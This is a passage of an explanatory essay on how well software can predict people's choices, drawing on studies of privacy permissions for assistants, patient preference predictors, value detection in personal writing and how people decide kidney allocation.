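The full system correctly predicted whether participants would agree to share 85% of the time. Participants had agreed in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time. Without a record of a person's earlier choices, the system used facts such as age and attitude to AI and was right 67% of the time, slightly less often than always predicting "share". With a record of one to four earlier tasks, it was right 78% of the time. The full system made about half as many errors as always predicting "share" would have, which is encouraging for a bot that learns from choices.

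However, the test left out the harder decisions. On average, participants chose "always" or "never" for only about 45% of requests, and for the rest they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The system would also have shared about 15% of the data that people never wanted to share. It could reach 94% accuracy by deciding only when it was very confident, but would then leave about three quarters of the decisions to the user.

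The system also worked best for people whose choices varied little between domains. It predicted one such participant's choices correctly 98% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time about another participant, who shared data freely with smart-home, travel and health tools but usually refused social, financial and shopping tools. Wu and colleagues suspect that the system applied patterns from one group of domains to the other. Using a single profile for every device would lead to the same mistake. About 46% of participants allowed nearly the same share of requests in every domain, so the Etzionis' three types may fit many people reasonably well.

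### Stated concerns and actual privacy choices

Many people say they care about privacy but give away personal data easily, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Participants in the permission study showed some of this. Those who named finance as a privacy concern agreed to always share 22.4% of the financial data requested, compared with 22.2% for all participants. People with concerns about entertainment were slightly more willing to share that data than average. Concerns made a clear difference for travel, where people with concerns agreed to always share 20% of the data, compared with 36% for all participants, and a smaller difference for shopping.

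The choices were imaginary, so they can't show how far people's real behaviour departs from their stated concerns. The gap may well be wider in real life, where someone booking a flight in a hurry isn't reminded about privacy. Wu and colleagues had asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them with every request that the assistant might collect data it didn't need.

The Etzionis would trust the choices over the stated concerns, but some of the choices were mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed certain data, they shared it 78% of the time. A bot that learned from these choices would keep sharing the data, even though the owner would object if they knew the tool didn't need it.

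### Patients who cannot choose

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask relatives what treatment the patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. William Smucker and colleagues reported in 2000 that the most common choice among elderly patients predicted a patient's wishes about life-sustaining treatment as accurately as the patient's chosen representative did.

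In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use the wishes of similar patients to estimate what an unconscious patient wants. Such a program could do as well as the family using only a few facts about the patient, such as age and sex, so its accuracy would not show that anyone had read the patient's values. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model that would learn from material such as the patient's own writing. It would be hard to test, because researchers can check its predictions only against the wishes of people well enough to state them, and those wishes may change with illness.

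### Values in a person's writing

A personalised predictor would depend on how well programs can recognise values in personal texts. An older method counts words that researchers have linked to each of Schwartz's ten values. Fischer, Karl and colleagues tested this method on short stories that people wrote about important events in their lives (*Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, 2022). The scores barely correlated with the writers' answers to a values questionnaire, averaging 0.07 in a study of 106 people and 0.12 in one of 152. When another 150 people wrote stories about ambiguous material instead of their own lives, the average correlation was 0.01.

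Texts that are longer or more directly about values may predict a person's values a little better. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same list of words gave correlations of 0.10 to 0.16 for Facebook posts and 0.12 to 0.31 for essays, but the essay writers had been asked to describe their values. The topic of a text also affects which values appear prominent in it. Achievement was more prominent in the life stories than in the questionnaires, probably because people who describe a great challenge tend to write about succeeding. A bot that read mostly work emails would get a similarly skewed picture of a person's values.

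Language models might do better than word counts because they can take account of context, but the evidence on personality is not promising. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models predicted people's personality scores from their writing, and most predictions stayed close to the average person's scores. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, instead tried to predict which values a reader would see in someone else's text. Five people read 50 short comments on energy policy and marked the values each comment expressed. Their agreement was almost no better than chance. A small language model predicted a reader's choices better when it had examples of how that reader had judged the comments' tone, emotions, arguments and topics. With ten examples, its average score rose from 0.22 to about 0.35, where 1 is perfect.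 Five readers are too few to settle much, but if people can't agree on which values a comment expresses, researchers have no obvious standard for checking a program's answer.

### How people decide who gets a kidney

A program may predict most of a person's choices and still misrepresent how the person makes them. The repeated kidney surveys recorded which patient people chose but not why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of choice and asked them to explain their reasoning.

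Ten of the 20 participants treated at least one feature of a patient in a more complicated way than giving it a fixed weight, such as by applying a threshold. Suppose a woman thinks a transplant should give a patient at least five more years of life, but any years beyond that shouldn't count. She would choose a patient who would gain six years over one who would gain two, but wouldn't mind whether a kidney went to someone who would gain 10 years or 14. The difference is four years in both pairs, so a model with a fixed weight per year predicts an equally strong preference in both. It would underestimate her preference in the first pair and predict one she doesn't have in the second.

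Some participants simplified the choice by considering only a few features, and some gave patients points for their advantages. Suppose one patient has waited a month longer and has one more dependant, while the other would gain 20 more years of life. Someone who gives one point per advantage would choose the first patient by two to one, though they might well choose the second if they considered how large each advantage is.

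More flexible models can represent thresholds and shortcuts, but they need more answers to identify a person's rule. Two rules may agree in nearly every case a bot has seen but disagree in an unusual one. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should match how people decide as well as what they decide, partly because people expect a machine to justify a moral choice. That seems less important for a thermostat than for a hospital, though even a thermostat may have to act in a situation its owner has never faced.

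Four participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their decisions. Some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. A model trained on their choices would treat a hesitant answer like a firm one unless the data also included how confident they were. Their explanations may also be unreliable, since people can give convincing reasons for opinions they never held. And 20 interviews can't show how common each way of deciding is. Thirteen of the participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a lot of human oversight.
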